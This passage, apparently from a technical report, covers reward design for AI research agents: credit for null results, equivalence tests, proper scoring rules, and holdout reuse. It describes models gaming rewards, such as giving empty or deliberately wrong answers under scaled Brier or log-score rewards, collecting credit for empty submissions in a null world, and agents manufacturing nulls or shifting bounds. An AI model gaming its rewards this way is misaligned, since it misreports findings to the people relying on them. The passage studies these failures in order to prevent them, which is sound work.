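| After imitation, no payment | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After imitation, fixed 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After imitation, adaptive (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

After imitation, the adaptive reward for refusals beat the fixed reward of 0.2 on both measures of correctness. But training from scratch with γ = 1 gave 32.2% correct overall and 47.5% when the agent answered, both worse than with no reward for refusals. The fixed value of 0.2 was the best of several the researchers tried, so the table may somewhat overstate its performance.

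This experiment tested question answering with one small model, and its lesson applies only partly to data analysis. "Not enough information" corresponds to an imprecise null, where the data are too weak to settle the question, while "the effect is negligible" is a substantive answer that can be wrong. The adaptive formula needs questions with known answers to estimate p, and the reward for refusing is the same whether the agent gave up at once or after a thorough search. This design keeps the agent from giving up on everything, but it doesn't require evidence for a null.

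### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test requires evidence that an effect is negligible. Someone first sets the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The agent then estimates the effect and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The null result earns credit only if the whole confidence interval around the estimate lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This is usually a 90% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. With this interval, a true effect of exactly 0.2 passes as negligible at most 5% of the time.

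Suppose the true effect is zero and the standard error is 0.1. The interval extends 0.1645 on each side of the estimate, so it fits inside the bounds only if the estimate falls within 0.0355 of zero, which happens about 28% of the time. If the standard error is 0.05, the estimate can be up to 0.118 from zero, and the test passes about 98% of the time. The table assumes a trial with two equal groups.

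| Participants | Standard error | Passes if the true effect is 0 | Passes if the true effect is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 28% | 4% |
| 711 | 0.075 | 69% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 98% | 5% |

The reward therefore encourages precision. An agent that designs its own study gains by recruiting more participants. An agent with a fixed dataset can still narrow the interval honestly, for example by adjusting for what people earned before the programme began. An idle agent has no interval to submit, and an agent with 178 participants can't get the credit, whatever its results.

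That last case disadvantages an honest agent with a small dataset, whose correct report is "inconclusive". The scorer could give a small reward for that report, but this brings back the flat reward and its problems. It's safer to reward the report only when the scorer can verify that the data couldn't answer the question.

The scorer also needs a rule for results that pass both the significance test and the equivalence test. With a standard error of 0.05, an estimate of 0.11 is significantly different from zero, yet its 90% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.19 and passes the equivalence test. This result is best described as a real effect too small to matter, and a reward that allows only "effect" and "no effect" would mislabel it.

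### Bayes factors, power and planted effects

For a null result, a Bayes factor divides the probability of the data if there is no effect by their probability under a stated alternative. Suppose the alternative is that effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate is exactly zero. With a standard error of 0.5, the Bayes factor is 1.4, so the data barely favour the null. It rises to 5.1 with a standard error of 0.1 and to 10 with 0.05.

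Like the equivalence test, the Bayes factor separates a precise null from an imprecise one, but it depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the agent claims it expected effects with a standard deviation of 5, the imprecise study with a standard error of 0.5 also gets a Bayes factor of 10. The scorer therefore has to set the alternative, for the same reason it has to set equivalence bounds.

A power requirement applies to a study's design rather than its result. Power is the probability that a study would detect an effect of a given size. With a standard error of 0.1, a conventional test detects an effect of 0.2 about 52% of the time, and with 0.05 about 98%. A scorer could withhold reward for nulls from studies with less than, for example, 80% power. This screens out underpowered studies before they start, but it's a weak test of the finding. A study with 80% power can produce an estimate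 of 0.13 that misses significance, with an interval that reaches 0.25 and so doesn't rule out an effect of 0.2. It works better to require adequate power before a study runs and use an equivalence test to set the reward for its result.

All these calculations rely on the agent's analysis being sound, which the scorer can test by planting an effect. The scorer copies the job-training data, adds $20 a month to the participants' earnings in the copy, and gives the agent both versions without saying which is which. The scorer credits a null result on the original only if the agent finds the effect in the copy. *DrugTargetWorld* proposes this for real medical data, along with shuffled copies as known nulls, following a method that astronomers used to test the Kepler planet survey. No one has yet reported training a research agent this way. Adding the same amount to everyone's earnings would be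 easy to spot, because participants with no job would appear to earn exactly $20 a month, so the scorer would have to vary the effect's size and form.

### The null world in DrugTargetWorld

*DrugTargetWorld* shows how a reward for restraint can go to an agent that has done nothing. Each world is a simulated biobank of 54,000 participants, with genetic data, health records, outcomes and the levels of 2,941 proteins for all of them, and heart scans for 10,800. The agent must build its own measure of heart disease from these data, name the proteins that cause the disease, and state whether a drug should raise or lower each one. It has 30 turns and, in some episodes, a budget for simulated laboratory experiments. The proteins have code names, so the agent can't rely on published biology.

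Every world also contains misleading proteins. For example, one may track body weight, which worsens the disease, and another may rise because of the disease. The researchers ran nine models on 20 worlds with three budgets, for 540 episodes. Nineteen of the worlds have two to six causal proteins, and one has none.

Of the 100 points, 30 are for finding the causal proteins. The formula is 30 × recall × precision, where recall is the share of the causal proteins that the agent named and precision is the share of its named proteins that are causal. Recall has no meaning in the null world, so a special rule applies there:

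- Naming any protein as a cause normally earns 0.
- Naming none, and rejecting none as misleading, earns 15.
- Naming none but rejecting some earns 30 times the share of rejections that are correct, and a correct rejection must also identify the source of the bias.

An agent that examines suspicious proteins and rejects them must therefore be right about more than half of them to beat an agent that submits an empty form. The scorer also treats a missing submission as an empty one. Eight of the 27 null-world episodes earned the 15 points, six of them without a submission. The agents were probably not exploiting the rule, since they had been told that an episode without a submission would score nothing.

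| Model | Mean score (of 100) | Points for causal proteins (of 30) | Recall | Episodes with no valid submission (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 39.98 | 14.80 | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.38 | 15.81 | 64% | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 21.33 | 10.24 | 35% | 1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.92 | 5.27 | 34% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.41 | 2.94 | 20% | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 5.90 | 3.26 | 17% | 0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 1.46 | 1.12 | 2% | 40 |
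| Qwen3-8B | 1.31 | 0.70 | 2% | 14 |
| Devstral Small | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0% | 54 |

Devstral Small never found a causal protein, yet it averaged 0.75 points per episode for finding them. Over 60 episodes that is 45 points, which equals three awards of 15, one for each of its null-world episodes. Nearly its whole score therefore comes from credit for restraint it did not really exercise.

The damage is small because only one world in 20 is null. If half the worlds were null, an agent that never submitted anything would average 7.5 points, which is higher than the scores of five of the nine models on the actual set. Training could magnify the problem even at one in 20. The smaller open-weight models scored zero in 78% of their episodes, so the reward for an empty submission would be one of the few they received, much as the 0.05 was for the search agent.

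The agent named at least one protein in 16 of the 27 null-world episodes. This count overstates the agents' tendency to report positive findings, because they were told in the prompt for every world, including the null one, that a small number of proteins cause the disease. A fair test of null reporting has to allow for the possibility that no protein does.

*DrugTargetWorld* handles another kind of uncertainty better. Some worlds contain a pair of proteins that an agent can't tell apart using the biobank data, though only one causes the disease. An agent that names the right protein and has tested it in an experiment gets 25 points. An agent that reports it can't separate the two gets up to 17.5, and one that picks without testing gets nothing. Reporting a pair that the generator did not plant earns no points and lowers the credit for real pairs. An agent can't get this partial credit by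 staying silent, because it has to find the pair first.

Researchers have so far used *DrugTargetWorld* only for evaluation. The paper calls for any training on it to include audits for exploits, and it identifies one exploit that bears on null results. A simulated experiment that removes a protein returns an effect of exactly zero for every non-causal protein except one planted decoy. An agent trained on this could learn to recognise a null by the exact zero, which no real experiment would produce.

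### Ways to manufacture a null

Under a flat reward, an agent can hide a real effect by measuring badly. It could drop most of the sample, or replace monthly earnings with a yes-or-no question. An equivalence test prevents this when the added noise widens the interval, but not when an error shrinks the estimate. Suppose a programme has a true effect of 0.3 and the standard error is 0.05. A sound analysis would almost never call that effect negligible. If the agent's code scrambles two-thirds of the records of who took part, the expected estimate falls to 0.1 and the test passes about 64% of the time. A planted effect is a better safeguard here if the scorer adds it to the raw data, because the faulty code would shrink it too.

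An agent that picks its own questions can choose ones whose answer is obviously no, such as whether participants' record numbers predict their earnings. With enough data, its null results will pass any equivalence test. The scorer can prevent this by assigning questions from a pool in which null and real effects look alike, as Miao and colleagues did by giving the same study settings different effect sizes. If agents must choose their own questions, the reward could depend on how uncertain the answer was beforehand. A null result would receive a small reward if independent forecasters had given an effect a 2% chance, and a much larger one if they had given it 50%.

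An agent can also search many outcomes for a null result. Suppose a programme changes 20 independent outcomes by 0.2 each, which is enough to matter, and the standard error is 0.1. Each outcome has a 4% chance of passing as negligible, so an agent that tests all 20 has about a 56% chance of finding at least one that passes. The scorer should specify which outcome counts or require every outcome to pass.

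Finally, the agent can move the bounds. With a true effect of zero and a standard error of 0.1, widening them from ±0.2 to ±0.3 raises the chance of passing from 28% to 82%, and an agent can usually find a reason to call 0.3 a small effect. The scorer should fix the bounds before the agent sees any results, and base them on what the people who would use the finding consider too small to matter.

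## Proper scoring rules for estimated effect sizes

An equivalence test requires someone to decide which effects are too small to matter, and an agent can raise its score by changing that threshold. The scorer needs no threshold if the agent reports an estimate of the effect and how uncertain that estimate is. For the useless job-training programme, an honest report might put the effect at 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.22. The scorer grades the report by its distance from the true effect, whether or not the programme works, so a positive finding has no advantage over a null result.

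An agent will learn to state whatever uncertainty scores best, so the scoring formula has to be a proper scoring rule, under which the agent gets the best expected score by stating its actual uncertainty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts. The formulas below are penalties, so lower is better, and the reward is the negative of the penalty.

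### Why the Brier score makes honesty pay

Suppose an agent claims that a programme works and attaches a probability q to the claim. The Brier score is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the agent really believes the probability is p, it expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the probability q that the agent states, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, the probability it believes. An agent that believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if it states 30%, 0.30 if it states 0%, and 0.57 if it states 90%.

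The absolute error |q − y| rewards exaggeration, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. The agent that believes 30% expects an error of 0.42 if it reports 30% and 0.30 if it reports 0%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives this formula as its example of an improper rule.

### Four scores for an effect size

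Let θ be the true effect, in standard deviations so that outcomes measured in dollars and in days count equally.

Squared error is (r − θ)², where r is the reported effect. If the agent's belief about θ has mean m and variance s², its expected penalty is (r − m)² + s², so it does best to report the mean. The agent doesn't have to say how sure it is.

The log score is −log f(θ), where f is the probability density that the agent's stated distribution gives to the true effect. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this is

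½ ln(2πs²) + (θ − m)² / 2s²

The logarithmic term penalizes reporting a large uncertainty, and the fraction penalizes error relative to the reported uncertainty. If an agent reports half its real standard deviation, the fraction's penalty for each error is four times as large.

The interval score applies to a report such as "between l and u, with 95% confidence". It is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from θ to the interval, if θ lies outside)

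Here α is the probability that the interval leaves out, so the penalty for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the truth. If the agent raises the upper end slightly, the width penalty grows by that amount, but the miss penalty shrinks by 40 times as much if the truth lies above the interval. The expected increase and decrease balance when the chance of the truth lying above is one in 40, or 2.5%, which is the probability that an honestly reported 95% interval leaves on each side.

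The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

E|X − θ| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E denotes an average, and X and X′ are independent draws from the agent's stated distribution. It measures how far the stated distribution lies from the truth on average, then gives back half the average distance between two draws, so that an honest spread costs less than false precision. If the agent states a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel also describe it as the Brier score for the statement "the effect is at most t", added up over every possible t.

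These rules differ most in how they treat overconfidence. The log score's penalty has no upper limit, so one extremely overconfident report can outweigh hundreds of good ones. The CRPS stays finite even when a report assigned zero probability to the outcome, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out. That makes it safer for training, where early reports are often badly wrong.

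### The search over 20 outcomes, scored by size

Suppose the agent estimates all 20 effects of the useless programme, each with a standard error of 0.1. The estimate furthest from zero is typically about 2.1 standard errors away, or 0.21. Reporting it would earn the full point for significance, but its squared error is about 0.045. If the agent had fixed the outcome in advance, the estimate's expected squared error would be 0.01, the square of the standard error.

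A shrunken estimate, which the agent pulls toward zero, scores better still. If the true effects of such programmes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, equal to the standard error, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and zero, with an uncertainty of about 0.07. The table gives the penalties when the true effect is zero, with the lower two rows averaged over many trials.

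| Report | Squared error | Log score | 95% interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 20, reported as 0.21 with standard error 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.157 |
| Outcome fixed in advance, as estimated | 0.010 | −0.88 | 0.47 | 0.056 |
| Outcome fixed in advance, halved | 0.0025 | −1.48 | 0.28 | 0.029 |

Shrinking an estimate increases the expected error when the true effect is large. If the true effect is 0.2, halving the estimate raises the expected squared error from 0.01 to 0.0125. Across all programmes, though, halving cuts the average squared error from 0.01 to 0.005.

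Halving also removes most of the searched report's squared error, bringing it down to 0.011. An agent that looks at all 20 estimates together can do better. They scatter by about 0.1, as the standard error alone would produce, so the agent has little reason to think that any outcome moved. It should report an effect close to zero for each. The other 19 tests, which an agent would want to hide under a significance reward, improve the report here.

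### Scoring without knowing the true effect

With real data, nobody can supply θ. The scorer can use an independent estimate Y instead, for example from participants whose data the agent never saw. If Y is right on average and has variance v, then for any report r

E(r − Y)² = (r − θ)² + v

Squaring r − Y = (r − θ) − (Y − θ) gives a cross term that averages to zero, because the error in Y averages to zero and is unrelated to the report. The error in Y therefore adds the same v to every report's expected penalty, which leaves the ranking of reports unchanged. With a standard error of 0.1 in Y, a report of 0.21 on a null effect has an expected penalty of about 0.055 and a report of zero has one of 0.01, so the gap is still 0.045.

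This holds only on average. The report of zero scores worse than the report of 0.21 whenever Y exceeds about 0.106, which happens 14% of the time, so the scorer needs many questions or a precise Y. Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, show how much precision helps. They simulated 1,500 days of market returns and compared 1,000 one-day-ahead forecasts from the correct model of volatility with those from three cruder models. When they scored the forecasts against a noisy daily measure, the test statistics favouring the correct model were about 0.8 to 1.0, which chance could easily produce. A more precise measure, built from five-minute returns, raised them to between 3.5 and 4.0.

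If Y comes from the data that the agent analysed, independence fails. The same fluke that made one outcome look best would then confirm it, and an agent that repeated the scorer's estimate would get a perfect score.

Bias in Y does more damage, because more data can't average it away. Suppose the follow-up survey misses participants who did badly, so that Y is 0.1 too high on average. The expected penalty becomes (r − θ − 0.1)² + v, and the best report is 0.1 above the truth. If the programme has no effect, a report of 0.15 now has a lower expected penalty than a report of zero. For squared error, Holzmann and Klar's algebra implies that the bias changes the difference between two reports' expected penalties by twice the bias times the gap between the reports. Training on these scores would teach the agent to reproduce the survey's bias.

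Scores for whole distributions need a correction even when Y is unbiased, because noise in Y favours reports that are too wide, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains. Suppose an agent knows an effect to within a standard deviation of 0.05, and Y has a standard error of 0.1. To the agent, Y has a standard deviation of 0.112, so it scores best by stating more than twice its real uncertainty about the effect. *Properization* (2018) corrects this by having the scorer add the known noise to the agent's stated distribution before computing the CRPS. The agent can then state 0.05 without lowering its expected score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) treats the equivalent problem for yes-or-no claims, where the scorer's verdict has known error rates.

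### Training a model to state its confidence

The best-developed use of a proper scoring rule in training language models concerns answers to questions, not effect sizes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest agent whose answer has probability p of being right expects p − p(1 − p), which is p². That rises with p, so the agent always gains by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be right.

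The log score has no such guarantee. Under it, the honest agent expects a reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. An agent that is 50% sure of its best answer expects −0.19 for giving it, but 0 for giving an answer it knows is wrong with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness removes this incentive under any proper rule with a bounded penalty, but that no finite reward removes it under the log score.

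They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which need facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares results on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six benchmarks that the model had not trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

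| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other six: accuracy | Other six: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR with log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

Rewarding correctness alone trained the model to state 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of that overconfidence on HotpotQA, the dataset it trained on, but lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from its reward. On unfamiliar benchmarks, RLCR's calibration error was still 0.21, too large to rely on the model's stated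 confidence. RLCR also improved calibration less on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, a newer model, where the error fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

The bottom row shows the risk of making calibration the goal. Damani and colleagues started from the correctness-trained model and rewarded only the Brier score. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but useless.

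They also left out a step that many training procedures include, dividing each group's rewards by their spread. When Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent, this rescaling made a refusal worth 0.05 count as much as a correct answer. Rescaling is especially risky here because a scoring rule stays proper only if its penalties keep their relative sizes.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several answers at once, each with its own confidence, and averaged their Brier scores. On a medical benchmark, models trained to list three diagnoses named a larger number of correct diagnoses. But their first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained with RLCR to give only one.

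### Which confidence rewards agents can hack

The log score led a model to answer wrongly on purpose in a toy task, where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution and could submit an invalid answer, but it did not have this effect on the HotpotQA model. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) later reported the problem on ordinary benchmarks.

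A reward can be written as two functions of the agent's stated confidence q, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. An honest agent has no reason to answer wrongly on purpose if the confidence part is a proper scoring rule and, at almost no confidence, a right answer scores at least as high as a wrong one. If RLCR's Brier penalty is multiplied by k, a right answer with zero confidence scores 1 − k and a wrong one scores 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. At k = 2, an agent that honestly reports its chance p of being right expects p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so the agent does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

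Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several such rewards. The table gives accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions in DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, and in a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath easy | DeepMath hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
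| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 29.2% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits a model that gives up where it is least sure, and some of its final responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath it stopped giving right answers altogether. The hacking did not always occur. The log score reduced accuracy by only about a point on the unmodified HotpotQA, which agrees with the result of Damani and colleagues. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the hacking occurs.

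The hybrid in the bottom row meets both conditions, but accuracy on DeepMath still fell by more than a quarter. Training may not produce honest behavior even when honesty provably earns the highest reward.

An agent can be wrong on purpose only if it chooses the claim its confidence applies to. If the scorer asks for the programme's effect on earnings after 12 months, the agent has to give a distribution for that quantity and can't substitute a claim it knows is false. The problem returns if agents write their own hypotheses and the scorer rewards only calibration. An agent could then claim that job training makes people taller, assign that claim a probability of zero, and get a perfect score.

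### From answers to numbers

No published study appears to have trained a data-analysis agent on effect-size scores. Weston and colleagues used a proper scoring rule to score the ranges agents gave in heat-conduction tasks, but only for evaluation. Fisher-R1's reward measures closeness to a p-value, not to an effect size.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, come closest to rewarding effect-size estimates with a proper scoring rule. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict numbers, such as how fast a piece of code will run or how well a molecule dissolves. The model makes 12 predictions for each input, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores them together as a sample from the model's predictive distribution. Each prediction's reward is how much worse the group's score would be without it.

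In one of their examples, the true value is 5 and the predictions are 3, 4 and 8. The prediction of 8 has the largest squared error. But when predictions are rewarded for their contribution to the CRPS, 8 and 4 each earn 0.36 and 3 earns 0.11, because 8 is the only prediction above the truth and 3 adds little to 4. A squared-error reward would push all the predictions toward a single value, whether or not the model had grounds for that certainty.

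On the code-speed task, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for training on squared error. On the three molecular tasks, the typical error fell by 1% to 8%. These tasks have known answers and no dataset to analyse, so the model doesn't have to choose outcomes, samples or tests. The method also expresses uncertainty through the spread of repeated predictions, whereas a research agent has to state it in a single report. The results make it plausible that CRPS-based training would work for effect sizes, but they don't show that it would.

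### Scoring well without finding the truth

A proper scoring rule maximizes an agent's expected score when it answers a given question honestly, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing easy questions. Under RLCR's reward, an honest agent that is correct with probability p expects to earn p². It therefore earns nearly 1 for a claim that is obviously true, but expects only 0.49 for a claim about an open question on which it is 70% sure. With effect sizes, an agent can raise its expected score by choosing outcomes that it can estimate very precisely from its data. As with null results, the simplest remedy is for the scorer to assign the questions.

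If agents must choose their own claims, the scorer can reward improvement over a baseline forecast made without the agent's analysis. The reward is the baseline's penalty minus the agent's penalty. An agent gains nothing by repeating a trivial claim, because the baseline forecast is already right about it. The rule stays proper because the agent's report doesn't affect the baseline's penalty.

The improvement over the baseline has to be measured as a difference, not a percentage. *Forecasting* (2020) lists percentage improvement as an improper score in common use. Suppose the baseline gives a claim a 10% chance and the agent believes 30%. The baseline's Brier penalty is 0.81 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. Calculating a percentage means dividing by these penalties, so the same error by the agent counts 81 times as much when the claim is false. The report that maximizes the agent's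 expected score then drops from 30% to about 0.5%.

An agent can also copy the base rate. If ten of 100 programmes work, an agent that answers "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, without analysing any data. An agent that runs one test per programme, with 80% power, can answer 64% after a significant result and about 2% otherwise, which lowers its score to 0.048. A reward for improving on the base rate's score would give the testing agent 0.042 and the copying agent nothing.

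The incentive to analyse is weaker for effect sizes. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero and estimates have a standard error of 0.1, an agent that always reports zero has an expected squared error of 0.01, the same as one that reports its raw estimates. An agent must combine the data with the base rate to reduce the error to 0.005. An untrained agent whose analyses often fail would score below one that always reports zero, and could settle into reporting zero before it learned to do better. Subtracting a baseline won't prevent this when training compares attempts at the same question, because it changes every attempt's score by the same amount. Teaching the agent by imitation first, as Zhang and colleagues did with their search agent, seems more promising.

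The incentive for honesty also disappears when a lab runs many agents and keeps only the report with the best score. Suppose 20 agents judge the same four independent claims, and all know that each claim has a 60% chance of being true. If everyone says 60%, they tie, and picking one at random gives each a 5% chance of being kept. An agent that says 65% instead beats all the others whenever at least three claims turn out true, which happens 48% of the time. Its expected Brier score worsens only from 0.24 to 0.2425. Once the others copy it, an agent has to exaggerate further to stand out, so selection comes to favour the agent that took the largest gamble that paid off.

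Adding more questions doesn't help, because a small exaggeration still beats many identical honest reports about half the time. The lab can instead reward each report according to its own score, regardless of how the others scored. If it can keep only one report, it can choose the winner by lottery, with each agent's chance increasing linearly with its score relative to the average of the others. Maximizing the expected score then also maximizes the chance of winning, so the agents should go back to reporting 60%.

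## Scoring findings on held-out and replication data

A score based on an independent estimate needs data that the agent has not seen. The scorer usually holds out some data while the agent forms its claim, then uses that data to score the claim. Nobody has to know the true answer, so the method works on real questions. The agent can also search as widely as needed, because a fluke in one set of data rarely reappears in another.

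For the job-training trial, the procedure could go like this:

1. The scorer puts a random half of the participants in an exploration set and locks the other half away.
2. The agent tries any outcomes, subgroups and models it wants on the exploration set.
3. It submits one claim, such as "the programme raises employment after 12 months", along with the code that tests it. After this, neither can change.
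4. The scorer runs the code once on the locked half.
5. The agent earns a point if the effect is significant there too.

If the programme is useless, the agent has a 5% chance of earning the point, whichever of the 20 outcomes it picks. Under the significance reward, searching raised that chance to 64%. If the programme improves one of the outcomes, searching helps the agent find it.

This simple reward still gives no credit for null results. The scorer can fix that by using the locked half of the data to run an equivalence test or to score an estimated effect size.

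### What one replication adds

Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. They detect real effects with 80% power, and p-hacking has raised their false-positive rate to 64%. The table shows what happens to these hypotheses over two replications. Each replication uses a 0.05 threshold, has 80% power and leaves the agent no further choices.

| Stage | Real effects | No effect | Share that are real |
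|---|---|---|---|
| All hypotheses | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Significant after p-hacking | 80 | 576 | 12% |
| Significant in one replication | 64 | 29 | 69% |
| Significant in a second | 51 | 1 | 97% |

The p-hacked result is almost no evidence of a real effect, because a real effect is only 1.25 times as likely as a null one to produce it (80% against 64%). In the replication, a real effect is 16 times as likely as a null one to pass. If the scorer also requires the effect to have the same sign as before, half as many false findings pass, and the share of passing findings that are real rises from 69% to 82%.

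A split dataset gives a weaker test than this. If the whole dataset has 80% power, half of it has about 51%. Even if exploration found the same 80 real effects, only 41 would pass, and 59% of the confirmed findings would be real.

A failed claim should also lose points, or the agent gains by always claiming an effect. Only 14% of the p-hacked findings above would pass the first replication. If the reward deducts a quarter of a point for a failure, a claim is worth submitting only when its chance of passing is above 20%, so the agent does better to withhold such findings or look for stronger evidence.

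### Four sources of unseen data

| Source | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Flukes of one sample, including those found by p-hacking | Any bias in how the whole dataset came about |
| Later period | Also patterns that held only for a time | Faults that recur in every period |
| Another population | Also effects that depend on local conditions | Biases common to both places |
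| Newly run study | Also faults in the original measurement and recruitment, and confounding if the new study assigns treatment at random | Mistakes that the new study copies from the old one |

Failures become harder to interpret further down the table. A programme that helped people find work in 2019 may have stopped helping in 2020, when jobs were scarce. An agent that made a correct claim about 2019 would score zero if the claim were tested on 2020 data. The claim should therefore specify its period and population, and the scorer should test it only within them, unless the aim is to reward findings that generalise.

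### Why a holdout wears out

Held-out data give a fair test only while the agent's choices don't depend on them. If a lab tests 20 agents' frozen claims on the same held-out half of the data and keeps whichever one passes, it is using the holdout to search for a positive result. If the lab knows how many claims it tested, it can compensate by dividing the significance threshold by that number, which for 20 claims lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025.

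Correction is harder when each claim depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each kept set matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 61% on the leaderboard but still 50% on new labels, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject.

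An analyst can do the same thing by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random noise. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of the strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes, so it was no longer an independent test.

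Reinforcement learning creates this kind of dependence even if the agent never sees a score, because training makes high-scoring claims more likely. An agent that trains on the same dataset many times can learn which claim passes on its locked half, even if each claim is frozen. A developer can reduce the problem by training on many datasets, using each only a few times, and setting aside some questions that are never used for rewards.

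### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, makes a holdout last longer by limiting what each answer reveals. The analyst has full access to the training data and can ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of people whose employment a model predicts correctly. Someone first sets a tolerance T, a noise level and a budget B. For each query, the algorithm then does the following:

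1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by no more than T plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus random noise, and lowers B by 1.
4. When B reaches 0, it stops answering.

In step 2 the analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree, since anyone with the training data could compute the training average. Step 3 reveals more, but the noise hides the influence of any single record. The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual.

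The guarantee covers m queries, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the true population average, provided the number of held-out records is at least on the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of queries, m, appears only inside logarithms, so it can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. But the number of overfitted queries, which use up the budget, must grow more slowly than the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points to this limit and proposes an alternative that can test a wider class of hypotheses.

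The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 17 million held-out records. Dwork and colleagues ran their simulation with only 10,000 records and looser settings than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% accuracy. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes more from simulations like this than from the theorem.

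A replication test gives a pass or a fail instead of an average. For such tests, the same researchers offer SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout until it has returned "yes" a set number of times. Capping the yeses limits the number of possible answer sequences, and the proof multiplies the error rate by that number. If an agent submits 100 false claims and the answers stop after two passes, the multiplier for the hundredth claim is 5,051. To guarantee that this claim passes at most 5% of the time, the scorer would have to lower its threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00001.

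### The Ladder

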